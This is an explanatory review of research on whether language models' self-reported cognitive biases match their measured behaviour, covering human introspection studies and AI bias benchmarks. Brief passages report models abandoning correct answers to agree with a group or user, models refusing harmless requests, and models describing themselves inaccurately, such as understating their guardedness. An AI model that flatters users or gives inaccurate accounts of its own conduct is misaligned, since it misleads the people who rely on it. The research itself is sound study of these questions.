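# Whether language models' self-reported biases match their measured behavioural biases

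## What is compared, and how well people do at the same task

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment, given all the text so far. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. Many recent models write out some working before they answer, which researchers call the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. People use these models for arithmetic and code, and also for questions of judgement, such as whether to keep funding a late project or what salary to offer.

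Human judgement shifts with things that should make no difference. An irrelevant number pulls a later estimate towards it (anchoring). A choice changes when the same options are described as losses instead of gains (the framing effect). People stay with a failing course of action because they chose it or have already invested in it (escalation of commitment). Language models show such shifts too, though not always in the human direction, and because they answer in ordinary language, anyone can ask them about it. A self-report is a model's own statement about how it behaves, how it would behave, or why it answered as it did. A behavioural bias is the shift an experimenter measures in the model's answers. Asking takes far fewer calls to a model than measuring does. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, made 12,350 calls to test six biases in seven models, while asking about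 the same six biases would take a handful. Whether self-reports can stand in for measurements depends on how closely the two agree.

### Four kinds of self-report

The least specific kind of self-report is a general claim, such as "I am prone to anchoring" or a rating of 3 out of 7 on a questionnaire item. Because it names no situation, researchers can only compare it with an average over many test items, and they have to decide which items to include.

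A prediction of one's own behaviour is narrower and easier to check. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict rates, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in a given exam subject after the user pushed back. They then ran the exam and measured the actual rates. They also varied how much the models saw before predicting, from a bare description of the situation to the exact test questions.

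Stated confidence ("I am 90% sure") is about whether an answer is correct. The matching behavioural measure is the share of correct answers among all those given with the same stated confidence. Agreement between the two is called calibration.

An explanation gives reasons for a particular answer, either in the reply or in the reasoning trace. An experimenter can test the explanation by removing a feature from the prompt. If the answer changes whenever the feature is removed, but the reasoning trace rarely mentions the feature, researchers say the model has an unverbalised bias.

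Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A model could correctly predict that an irrelevant number will sway it in four cases out of ten, perhaps because its training text included articles about anchoring in language models. It could still leave the number out of its explanation in all four cases.

### Measuring a behavioural bias

The standard method uses matched prompts. Kraishan took 30 short managerial scenarios from an existing benchmark, each in a control version and a treatment version. Both carry the same information relevant to the decision; the treatment version adds the manipulation, such as an anchor, a loss frame or a prior commitment. The model answers by picking an option on a scale of 7 or 11 points. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, each version ran ten times in each setting, and the two averages give the bias score:

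s = k × (treatment mean − control mean) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of points on the scale, so n − 1 is the largest possible shift and s always lies between −1 and +1. The benchmark sets k to +1 or −1 for each item so that a positive score means a shift in the direction the bias produces in people. For example, on an 11-point scale where a high anchor should raise the answer, k = +1. If the model averages 5.0 without the anchor and 6.5 with it, then s = 1.5/10 = 0.15. On an item where the human bias lowers the answer, k = −1, and the same rise gives s = −0.15, because the irrelevant feature moved the model's answer in the opposite direction from people's.

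Signed scores can cancel out when averaged. A model that scores +0.3 on one item and −0.3 on another has a mean score of zero, even though an irrelevant feature affected it both times. Kraishan therefore analyses the magnitude |s| as well as the signed score. However, random variation between runs pushes the magnitude above zero even in a model with no bias.

A bias score doesn't show which answer was better, and the control answer of 5.0 may be a poor one. The score also depends on the prompt writer correctly judging which information is irrelevant. If a sensible analyst would take a scenario's "anchor" figure into account, a model that ignores it is making a mistake.

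Experimenters can measure bias in a single decision by a language model, as *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. They delete the biasing detail and run the same model on the same case again. The difference between this blinded answer and the original is the bias in that case. Such a test is impossible with people, because nobody can make a manager forget a candidate's name and decide again.

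### Three standards for a match

Suppose a model puts its own anchoring at 0.2 and the test gives 0.3. Whether that counts as a match depends on the standard.

One standard is level, which is whether the reported bias is as large as the measured one. Blandfort and Pawar subtract the measured rate from the predicted rate and average the differences, so a negative result means the model understates its bias on average. A separate standard is order, which is whether the report is higher for the biases or situations where the measured effect is higher. The usual measure of order is the correlation between the two sets of numbers, which runs from −1 to +1. Blandfort and Pawar give a score of zero to a model that reports the same figure for everything, since it has not ranked anything.

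The remaining standard is that the report be specific to the model giving it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar use a generic-subject control, in which they ask the question again with the same information, but about capable AI agents in general. If the generic answer predicts the model's behaviour as well as the self-report does, the self-report is no evidence of privileged access, meaning knowledge of oneself that an outsider with the same text and records could not have.

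Some invented numbers show how the standards come apart. All are on the scale of the bias score.

| | Anchoring | Framing | Escalation | Average error | Correlation with measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | | |
| Report A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −1.0 |
| Report B | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.12 | +1.0 |
| Report C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | +1.0 |
| Answer about AI agents in general | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | +1.0 |

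Report A gets the average level right but the order exactly backwards. Its errors of −0.20 and +0.20 cancel, so careful studies also average the errors with their signs removed, which gives 0.13 here. Report B understates every bias by more than half but ranks them perfectly. Report C gets both level and order exactly right, but it still shows no self-knowledge, because the model gives the same three numbers for AI agents in general. If the generic answers in the last row were instead 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, which correlate at −0.5 with the measurements, Report B would contain information about this particular model that the generic answers lack, even though its level is badly off.

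Which failure matters depends on how the report is used. Report B can help a firm decide which bias to guard against first, but it would mislead a firm that wanted to know whether it needed any safeguard at all. Report C would serve both firms. A good textbook on AI systems would too, but they couldn't learn from it if this model were unusual.

A correlation can also be low for reasons other than inaccurate self-reports. Measured rates contain noise, so even a perfect predictor would not correlate perfectly with them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate the highest correlation that the noise permits and leave out cases where it is too low to be informative. If all models behave alike, there are also no differences between them for self-reports to predict.

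### How well people explain their own choices

People's results on the same test give a baseline for judging models. In the classic pessimistic account, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people explaining a choice usually report what they judge to be a plausible cause of such a choice, rather than consulting a memory of how they made it.

In one of their demonstrations, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

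In an unpublished experiment described by Nisbett and Wilson, Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky asked 60 students to guess how the average student had behaved in three psychology experiments. They told some of the students beforehand what one randomly chosen participant had done. This anchor had a huge effect on the guesses for some experiments and none for others, but the students reported moderate reliance on it for all three, so their reports did not show where it had more effect. People also made the opposite error of reporting an influence where none was detected. When a power saw ran in the corridor during a film screening, 55% of the viewers who heard it said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, though the ratings showed no detectable effect.

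The experiment most relevant to privileged access is one by Nisbett and Bellows, reported in the same article. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five details: the applicant's looks, her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and said how much the details had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered the same question in general terms, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked that person.

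The readers' reports about intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has just a general description. The generic-subject control applies much the same rule to language models.

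These studies have limits, several of which the two psychologists acknowledge. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Each correlation in the job-applicant study is based on five details and on group averages. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody could measure how the spilled coffee affected that reader's own rating. Individual readers may have known more about themselves than the averages show.

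### The bias blind spot

Other studies ask people how biased they are in general. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight biases in neutral language to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Because Stanford students may really be less biased than most people, a second survey asked 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, but they still rated themselves lower, at 5.05 against 5.85. The tendency to rate oneself as less biased than others is now known as the bias blind spot.

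The blind spot does not extend to every fault. The students rated themselves no better than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take, which people eventually notice in themselves. Pronin and colleagues take this as evidence that the blind spot is more than vanity and arises partly because people cannot observe their biases at work. Warning people about a bias does little to help them see it in themselves. In a follow-up, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average student, then read that 70 to 80% of people do this. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) accepted that their ratings had been too generous, while 13% thought they had been too modest.

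None of these surveys measured how biased each respondent was on the eight biases. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) came closer, with a 14-item questionnaire that subtracts a person's rating of themselves from their rating of the average American. On escalation of commitment, 172 respondents put themselves at 3.57 on a 7-point scale and the average American at 5.36. In later samples totalling 661 people, 85.2% showed a blind spot across the items as a whole. The questionnaire is reliable. Its items correlate with one another, and people who took it again eight days later got similar scores (a correlation of 0.80).

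But the blind-spot scores were almost unrelated to decision-making skill. One hundred people also took a set of decision tests, and their scores correlated at 0.14 with resistance to framing and 0.08 with resistance to sunk costs, the money already spent that drives escalation. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero, so people who claimed to be less biased than others were neither clearly better nor clearly worse at resisting these biases. I would not rely heavily on the exact figures, because the sunk-cost test was itself unreliable and the comparison used the total score, not the escalation item alone. Still, answers to any bias questionnaire can be stable and consistent with one another without tracking behaviour.

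### More favourable results

For decades, few researchers followed up the question of what people know about the causes of their choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, and noted that no empirical research programme was continuing it. Newer experiments with better measurement have produced results more favourable to introspection.

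In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, or of films, that differed on nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers used mathematical models of choice to estimate the weights that best explained each person's decisions, and correlated these with the weights the person had stated. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists who had read a description of the homes task expected 0.44.

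Part of this success was easy, because about half the participants in the homes studies had relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. A comparison with several hundred observers provides stronger evidence. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights. The participants had no such bonus but still did better, by 0.17 in average correlation for homes and 0.25 for films. Nisbett and Wilson had asked for evidence of this advantage over observers and had not found it. Earlier researchers may have missed it partly because they assumed that everyone weighs up all the attributes, which only 40% of these participants did.

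Unlike the size of a home, which is a good reason for renting it, anchors and order effects seem implausible as causes, so Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that people would be especially blind to them. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested this harder case in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* Across two studies, 727 people did tasks that each induced one of 11 classic biases, including anchoring, and then reported whether and how the bias had influenced them. Their reports correlated with the measured influence at 0.3 to 0.45, with large differences between individuals and many people close to perfect. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*, report that people can introspect on three classic visual biases, so even perception may be more open to introspection than psychologists assumed.

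A correlation of 0.3 to 0.45 means that the reports account for roughly 10 to 20% of the variation in measured influence. That is well short of what an auditor would want, but well above the zero that the stocking study might suggest. The correlation measures only how well people rank the influences on them. They can do this fairly well and still underestimate every influence, as in Report B, so the result is compatible with a bias blind spot. It is only an approximate benchmark for language models because it pools many people, whereas Blandfort and Pawar correlate predictions with behaviour across situations within a single model.

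## What behavioural experiments find about models' biases

Two large benchmarks measure many biases in language models at once, and smaller experiments examine anchoring and escalation of commitment in detail. Nearly every model tested changes its responses because of features that should not matter. The size and sometimes the direction of the change depend on the model, the bias and the exact test.

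### Thirty biases in twenty older models

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built the broadest benchmark, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They ranked a published list of 188 human biases by how often management research mentions each one, then took the top 30, replacing a few that they could not test on a language model or that duplicated others.

For each bias, the researchers wrote a control template and a treatment template, which are short texts with gaps. Both anchoring templates describe a manager who has to allocate a resource and offer eleven answers from 0% to 100%. The treatment template adds a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than a certain percentage. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, filled the gaps to suit a scenario, such as a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who is launching a new service package. It filled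 each shared gap once, and a program copied the text into the other template, so the finished prompts differed only in the extra question, which used 87% in this example.

The 200 scenarios covered eight manager positions in each of 25 industries. Each scenario had five versions, which made 1,000 pairs of prompts per bias and 30,000 pairs in all. The researchers checked 300 pairs by hand and found flaws in three. Each tested model answered the two prompts of a pair in separate calls, without access to its other answer.

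Malberg and colleagues score a pair by dividing the shift by the larger of the two answers. The bias score defined earlier divides it by the length of the scale instead. On a 7-point scale, a move from 1 to 2 scores 0.50 with their formula and a move from 6 to 7 scores 0.14, while the bias score is 0.17 for both. Figures from the two methods are therefore not interchangeable.

The 20 models tested are now mainly of historical interest. Their anchoring scores averaged 0.39 and ranged from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku, while their framing scores averaged 0.41. GPT-4o scored only 0.12 on escalation of commitment. On average, two biases ran strongly opposite to the human direction, with the models leaning towards change: status-quo bias (preferring to leave things as they are) and the disposition effect (selling investments that have gained while keeping those that have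 lost).

Malberg and colleagues also scored a simulated model that picked its answers at random. Its signed scores averaged zero, but their average magnitude was 0.54, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the real models. Magnitudes on this benchmark therefore reflect inconsistency as well as bias. A low magnitude can also be misleading. Llama 3.2 1B had one of the lowest averages, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of cases.

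### Model size and prompt detail

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases. Working with psychologists, the researchers wrote 220 scenario templates, filled each one in 25 ways and wrote each version at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts per model. They ran 20 of the models at several temperatures, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Across all models, they collected 2,887,500 responses.

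The researchers classed each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, without using control prompts. One of their examples is a choice between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as framing bias, because the first surgeon's patients survive 89% of the time. But a model that is bad at subtraction could make the same choice. The results are the percentages of answers consistent with a bias, which partly reflect ordinary competence and do not measure how much an irrelevant feature changed the model's answers.

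Those shares ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share fell to 30.6% at 32 billion parameters and was still 30.6% at 72 billion. Across all the models, the benefit of size also levelled off at around 32 billion parameters.

More detailed prompts slightly reduced the average share of bias-consistent answers, from 39.0% at the lowest level of detail to 34.5% at the highest. The share fell from 27.8% to 13.4% for availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind), but rose from 33.3% to 46.1% for overattribution (explaining behaviour by character when circumstances may be responsible). It changed little for anchoring. Some of the more detailed prompts also asked for objective, accurate or fair answers, so the comparison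 does not isolate the effect of background information.

The evidence on whether larger models are less biased is mixed. Malberg and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's size or general ability and its bias. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that larger or more advanced models answer questions about beliefs more rationally, but give more human-like answers to questions about preferences, departing from the standard economic theory of rational choice. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten belief questions right, while Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of the six preference questions. This difference could explain why a benchmark that mixes both kinds of question shows no overall trend. However, in the tests by Knipper and colleagues, larger Qwen2.5 models also did better on loss aversion, which concerns preferences. A model's size is therefore weak evidence for its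 claim to be less biased.

### Anchoring

In the classic anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel and then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) adapted this test for six small open models, the largest being Llama-2-7B. Its main results come from five similar questions, such as ones about Asian or French-speaking countries, because the original question may have been in the models' training data.

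Rather than collecting written answers, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that a model gives to each answer from 0% to 100%. After rescaling these 101 probabilities to add up to 1, the expected answer is

E = Σ i × p(i)

where p(i) is the probability of answering i%. The anchoring effect is E after the high anchor minus E after the low one. This method can detect a shift too small to change the model's most likely answer. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median effect across the models was 7.17 percentage points, or about 0.07 on the scale of the bias score. The human figure of 20 points is only a rough comparison, since it comes from a single question. Effects varied widely between models, and Llama-2-7B sometimes moved away from the anchor.

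Valencia-Clavijo also asked how much each part of the prompt contributed. The prompt has four parts: a scene ("The roulette wheel landed on"), a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor number itself. The other three parts can be present or absent in eight combinations. For each combination S, the method compares the log-probability of an answer with and without the anchor, and then averages the eight differences:

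β(i) = (1/8) × Σ [log P(i | S with anchor) − log P(i | S without anchor)]

This quantity is a Banzhaf value, which was first devised to measure voting power. Valencia-Clavijo averaged β over all 101 answers and compared the averages for the high and low anchors.

The two measures often disagreed. In Gemma-2B, a higher anchor raised both the expected answer and the anchor's contribution, but in GPT-Neo-125M it often raised the expected answer while lowering the contribution. The averaging may explain this. If an anchor added the same amount to the log-probability of every answer, the average β would rise but the rescaled probabilities would not change. The average measures how strongly the anchor supports percentage answers in general, not how far it pulls them upwards, so it would be a poor standard for checking a model's own account of what influenced its estimate.

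In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested a larger model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, for anchoring. The study used an index on which 0 means that the anchor has no effect and 1 means that the estimate moves as far as the anchor does. The median was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and about 0.95 on questions about invented quantities, compared with roughly 0.49 in people. Bose points out that the anchor was the only information available about the invented quantities, so using it may have been sensible. Determining whether the model anchors as people do would require questions on which it has partial knowledge.

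Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied a related effect in ten newer models that searched a small collection of documents. The first page of results always included one document that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer. Putting the document with the wrong answer first made the models adopt that answer more often, by 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect was detectable in nine of the ten models, but in only one when the prompt supplied all the relevant evidence instead. The two tasks differ in more than the need to search, but a model that looks unbiased on a questionnaire-style test may still depend on whatever it finds first.

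### Escalation of commitment

In a classic experiment on escalation of commitment, people invested company money in one of two divisions, learned how it had performed, and then divided a second sum between the two. They gave the original division the most when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran four versions of this task on o4-mini, with 6,500 trials in total.

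In the first version, o4-mini had $20 million to divide. In half the trials it had made the earlier investment itself, and in the other half it had inherited a predecessor's choice. After a bad result, it gave the original division an average of $4.65 million if the choice had been its own and $5.18 million if it had not. After a good result, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million. The model allocated money according to performance, and responsibility for a failed choice slightly reduced the amount it gave, by about 3% of the $20 million, which is the reverse of the human pattern.

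Even that small difference may have little to do with who made the choice. Barkett and colleagues told the model only in the own-choice trials that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement. This warning could make a model quicker to cut its losses.

In the second version, o4-mini advised the executive who had chosen the division. When the executive wanted to reinvest in a failing division, the model did not support the plan in any of 500 trials. The other results are harder to interpret because the article describes the same percentages both as support for the executive's plan and as support for escalation.

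In the third version, two copies of the model discussed a failing investment over three rounds of messages. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy was the decision-maker and the other its assistant, and in 99.2% when they were equals. However, the article also gives these two figures as the average share of money given to one division, and they cannot produce the overall average of 0.487 that it reports. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

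In the last version, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades and whose stock options depended on it. The prompt also mentioned a divorce and a child's college fees. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split and ran no matched version without the personal pressures, so the experiment shows that o4-mini will back a declining division when playing such a character, but not which detail caused it. Self-interest is as plausible a cause as past commitment, since the character stood to gain financially from the division.

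Other experiments more clearly distinguish the effect of a model's own earlier choice from the effect of someone else's. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked again, often with advice supposedly from another model. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when "xx" replaced it. In a further experiment, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model, and the rates were similar whether that answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

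Ownership of the earlier choice mattered a great deal for Gemma and hardly at all for o4-mini, possibly because the two tasks gave the models different evidence to use. On a latitude question, a model's own earlier answer is a clue to what it knows, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models use it this way. In the investment task, five years of poor results bear directly on the decision, so the earlier choice adds little. An experiment could test this conjecture by varying both who made the earlier choice and how strong the new evidence is, preferably in the same model.

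Past effort can also make a model less likely to change course, whoever made that effort. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten searches that had led nowhere, or a neutral record of similar length. The failed searches made eight of nine models less likely to switch to a productive line of search, by 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next and by between 3.6 and 17.4 points for the other seven. In a separate comparison, they described identical work either as the model's own or as a previous assistant's, and found no detectable difference. That null result is not strong evidence against ownership effects, because most of the models switched in the great majority of trials, which left little room for a difference to appear.

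"Do you stick with failing decisions?" has no single correct answer for a model, because its behaviour can depend on the setting. In experiments by Barkett and colleagues, o4-mini gave 23% of the money to a failing division it had chosen in one setting, and 69% to a failing division in another. Bose found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, but had told the model outright that continuing had poor prospects. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which people tend to pursue a goal after it has stopped being worthwhile, and most models differed from the human averages.

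### What limits the measurements

A study can run many trials on only a few test items. Valencia-Clavijo used five questions for each set of anchors, and Barkett and colleagues ran thousands of trials on variations of one business case. Repeating a prompt averages out random variation between runs, but not the differences between items. Suppose a model's true bias score varies across possible items with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average over five items then has a standard error of 0.3/√5, or about 0.13, no matter how many times each item is run. With 40 items, it would be about 0.05. Malberg and colleagues used 1,000 pairs per bias, but all the pairs for each bias follow the same basic test design.

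The wording of a test is another source of error in measuring bias. Bose describes Pagliaro's 2026 study of eleven biases in eight models, which separated random variation from the effect of rephrasing the test. For most of the biases, phrasing accounted for more of the uncertainty than random variation did. A model's self-report could therefore match its score under one phrasing but not under another.

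Many tests also resemble famous experiments that appear in models' training data. Bose tested how much this matters by running each experiment in its textbook form and in an invented form with the same structure. Bose also varied whether the model was told which effect was being studied or given the task as routine. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B. Conformity is the share of trials in which the model gave the same wrong answer as a unanimous group. The anchoring figures use the index described above, and the framing and sunk-cost figures are differences in choice rates.

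| | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Naming the experiment produced conformity and framing effects that were otherwise almost absent. In some conformity trials, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct answer and then overrode it to agree with the group. A test that mentions the bias can create the behaviour it is meant to measure, whether the model is acting out a known result or treating the name as an instruction. This is a particular risk when researchers ask for a self-report and run the behavioural test in the same conversation.

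Bose also tested conformity in two Llama models, but the other results come from one model, and each version of the framing test used a single scenario. The Llama models did not conform when the prompt only named the experiment. When the prompt also described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46.2% of textbook trials and 3.8% of invented ones, which suggests it was recalling the famous case.

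### Why textbook knowledge can mislead a model about itself

Training text contains decades of writing about human bias, so a model can answer questions about its own biases by repeating that literature. The table shows that if gpt-oss-120B gave the human figures as its own, it would greatly overstate its framing and sunk-cost effects in ordinary use, where nobody names the experiment. It would also understate its anchoring on invented quantities by about half.

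Predictions based on the textbook account of human biases would sometimes get even the direction wrong. People are said to prefer the status quo, but the models tested by Malberg and colleagues leaned towards change. People are also said to persist most with their own failures, but o4-mini gave slightly less to its own. In a 2026 experiment on longer reasoning, discussed later, the framing effect was also the reverse of the human one.

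Biases also differ between models. In Xiao and Yu's tests, when a user suggested a wrong answer before the search began, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, while Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The same self-description of confirmation bias therefore could not be accurate for both models.

### Less bias and better decisions

A lower bias score may not be an improvement, even when the measurement is accurate. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that attempts to remove cognitive biases from models rest on two doubtful assumptions, one of which is that biases do not help thinking. They reply that mental shortcuts often work well, and that a doctor who describes a treatment in terms of survival may be telling the patient something about how it compares with the alternatives.

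Correcting a model's bias can mean taking a moral position, which undermines the other assumption, that a model without biases would be neutral. In their example, a self-driving car will hit three pedestrians unless it swerves and hits one, and correcting a bias towards inaction means deciding that it should swerve. Because a shortcut can help in one setting and harm in another, somebody has to choose which biases a model should keep, and users around the world may not share that person's values.

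The argument is strongest where people disagree about the right answer or where the supposedly irrelevant feature carries information. It is much weaker when that feature is a number on a roulette wheel. If a model estimates the same percentage as 25 after one spin and 45 after another, at least one estimate is wrong. A score of zero also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since a manager who allocates 0% to every project would score zero on every test of this kind.

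In search tasks with known correct answers, Xiao and Yu gave models a wrong initial hypothesis and told them to look for evidence against whatever answer they currently favoured. With this instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened documents contradicting the hypothesis 7 percentage points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate while opening such documents only 1.5 points more often.

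## Questionnaire answers set against behaviour

Psychologists check a questionnaire by comparing people's answers with their behaviour. For example, they ask people how cautious they are, watch the same people play a game involving risk, and correlate the two sets of scores. Researchers now do the same with language models, mostly using questionnaires about personality, values and attitudes to social groups.

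In studies of people, each pair of scores comes from a different person, but researchers can collect pairs from models in two ways. They can test many models and check whether those that report more of a trait also show more of it, though such samples are small and many of the models share training data. Alternatively, they can test one model many times while changing its temperature, random seed or system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), and check whether its self-report and behaviour change together. A correlation near zero within one model may mean that the self-report is wrong, or that both scores varied too little to correlate. With either method, a correlation can show whether higher self-reports go with more of the behaviour, but not whether the level reported is accurate, because a caution score of 4 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular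 number of risks taken.

### Human personality scales

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve instruction-following models two questionnaires designed for people. One covers the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other covers self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, under different system prompts and temperatures, and then did several tasks in separate conversations.

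In a card game, the researchers told the model that some of the 32 cards would earn points and others would lose them, then asked how many it would turn over. In a stereotyping task, the model matched words to social groups. To measure honesty, the researchers asked factual questions, half about invented things, and recorded the model's confidence when it answered and again when it reviewed the answer. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model a moral dilemma, then repeated it with a user's opposing opinion and noted whether the model changed its answer.

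Research on people supplied the expected direction of each link between a trait and a task. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks, and people with strong self-regulation tend to stereotype less. In the models, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all links, 64% matched the human direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, and only the Qwen figure was clearly above chance.

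These percentages are weaker evidence against self-reports than they seem. Training models to follow instructions had made their Big Five answers about 40% less variable, so repeated runs of one model gave the researchers little variation to compare with its behaviour. A link in the wrong direction also doesn't show that a self-report was false. A model could correctly describe itself as talkative and still turn over few cards, and this design would count that as a failure because talkative people tend to be bolder.

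In a further experiment, Han and colleagues avoided the problem of too little variation by telling the models to adopt an agreeable personality. This changed the models' questionnaire answers a great deal but had little or no consistent effect on their behaviour. The researchers tested how well each measure distinguished the agreeable persona from the default one. The standardised coefficient was between 3.6 and 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and between −0.05 and 0.32 for sycophancy, depending on how they worded the persona. A persona with strong self-regulation gave a similar result, with coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9 for the self-report and −0.14 to 0.20 for risk-taking in the card game.

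### Scales designed for models

Human traits may be the wrong terms for describing a language model. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this objection by writing 300 new items about things models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

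Contreras then used factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together. It produced five scales: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusals), boldness (originality and strong opinions) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help). The items within each scale were highly consistent, scoring at least 0.93 out of 1.

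To measure behaviour, the study had the same 25 models reply to 20 ordinary user requests five times each, giving 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five qualities. Three of the models together rated all 2,500, but none rated replies from its own developer's models. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge models | Human ratings and judge models |
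|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Ratings by people and by judge models showed similar differences between the 25 models, but the models' self-reports matched neither well. Guardedness is the most informative example because the human ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average.

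Verbosity is a partial exception. Human ratings of it were noisy, with a reliability of 0.31, so even a perfect self-report would correlate with them at no more than √0.31, or about 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that limit, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity was also almost unrelated to the number of words a model wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

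The responsiveness figures suggest that checking self-reports only against judge models can overstate their accuracy. The self-reports look fairly accurate against the judge models, at 0.53, but score 0.18 against people who read some of the same replies. Models may apply the same idea of a helpful assistant when describing themselves and when judging one another. Contreras treats this as only suggestive, since the evidence for the difference is a single test with a p-value of 0.04.

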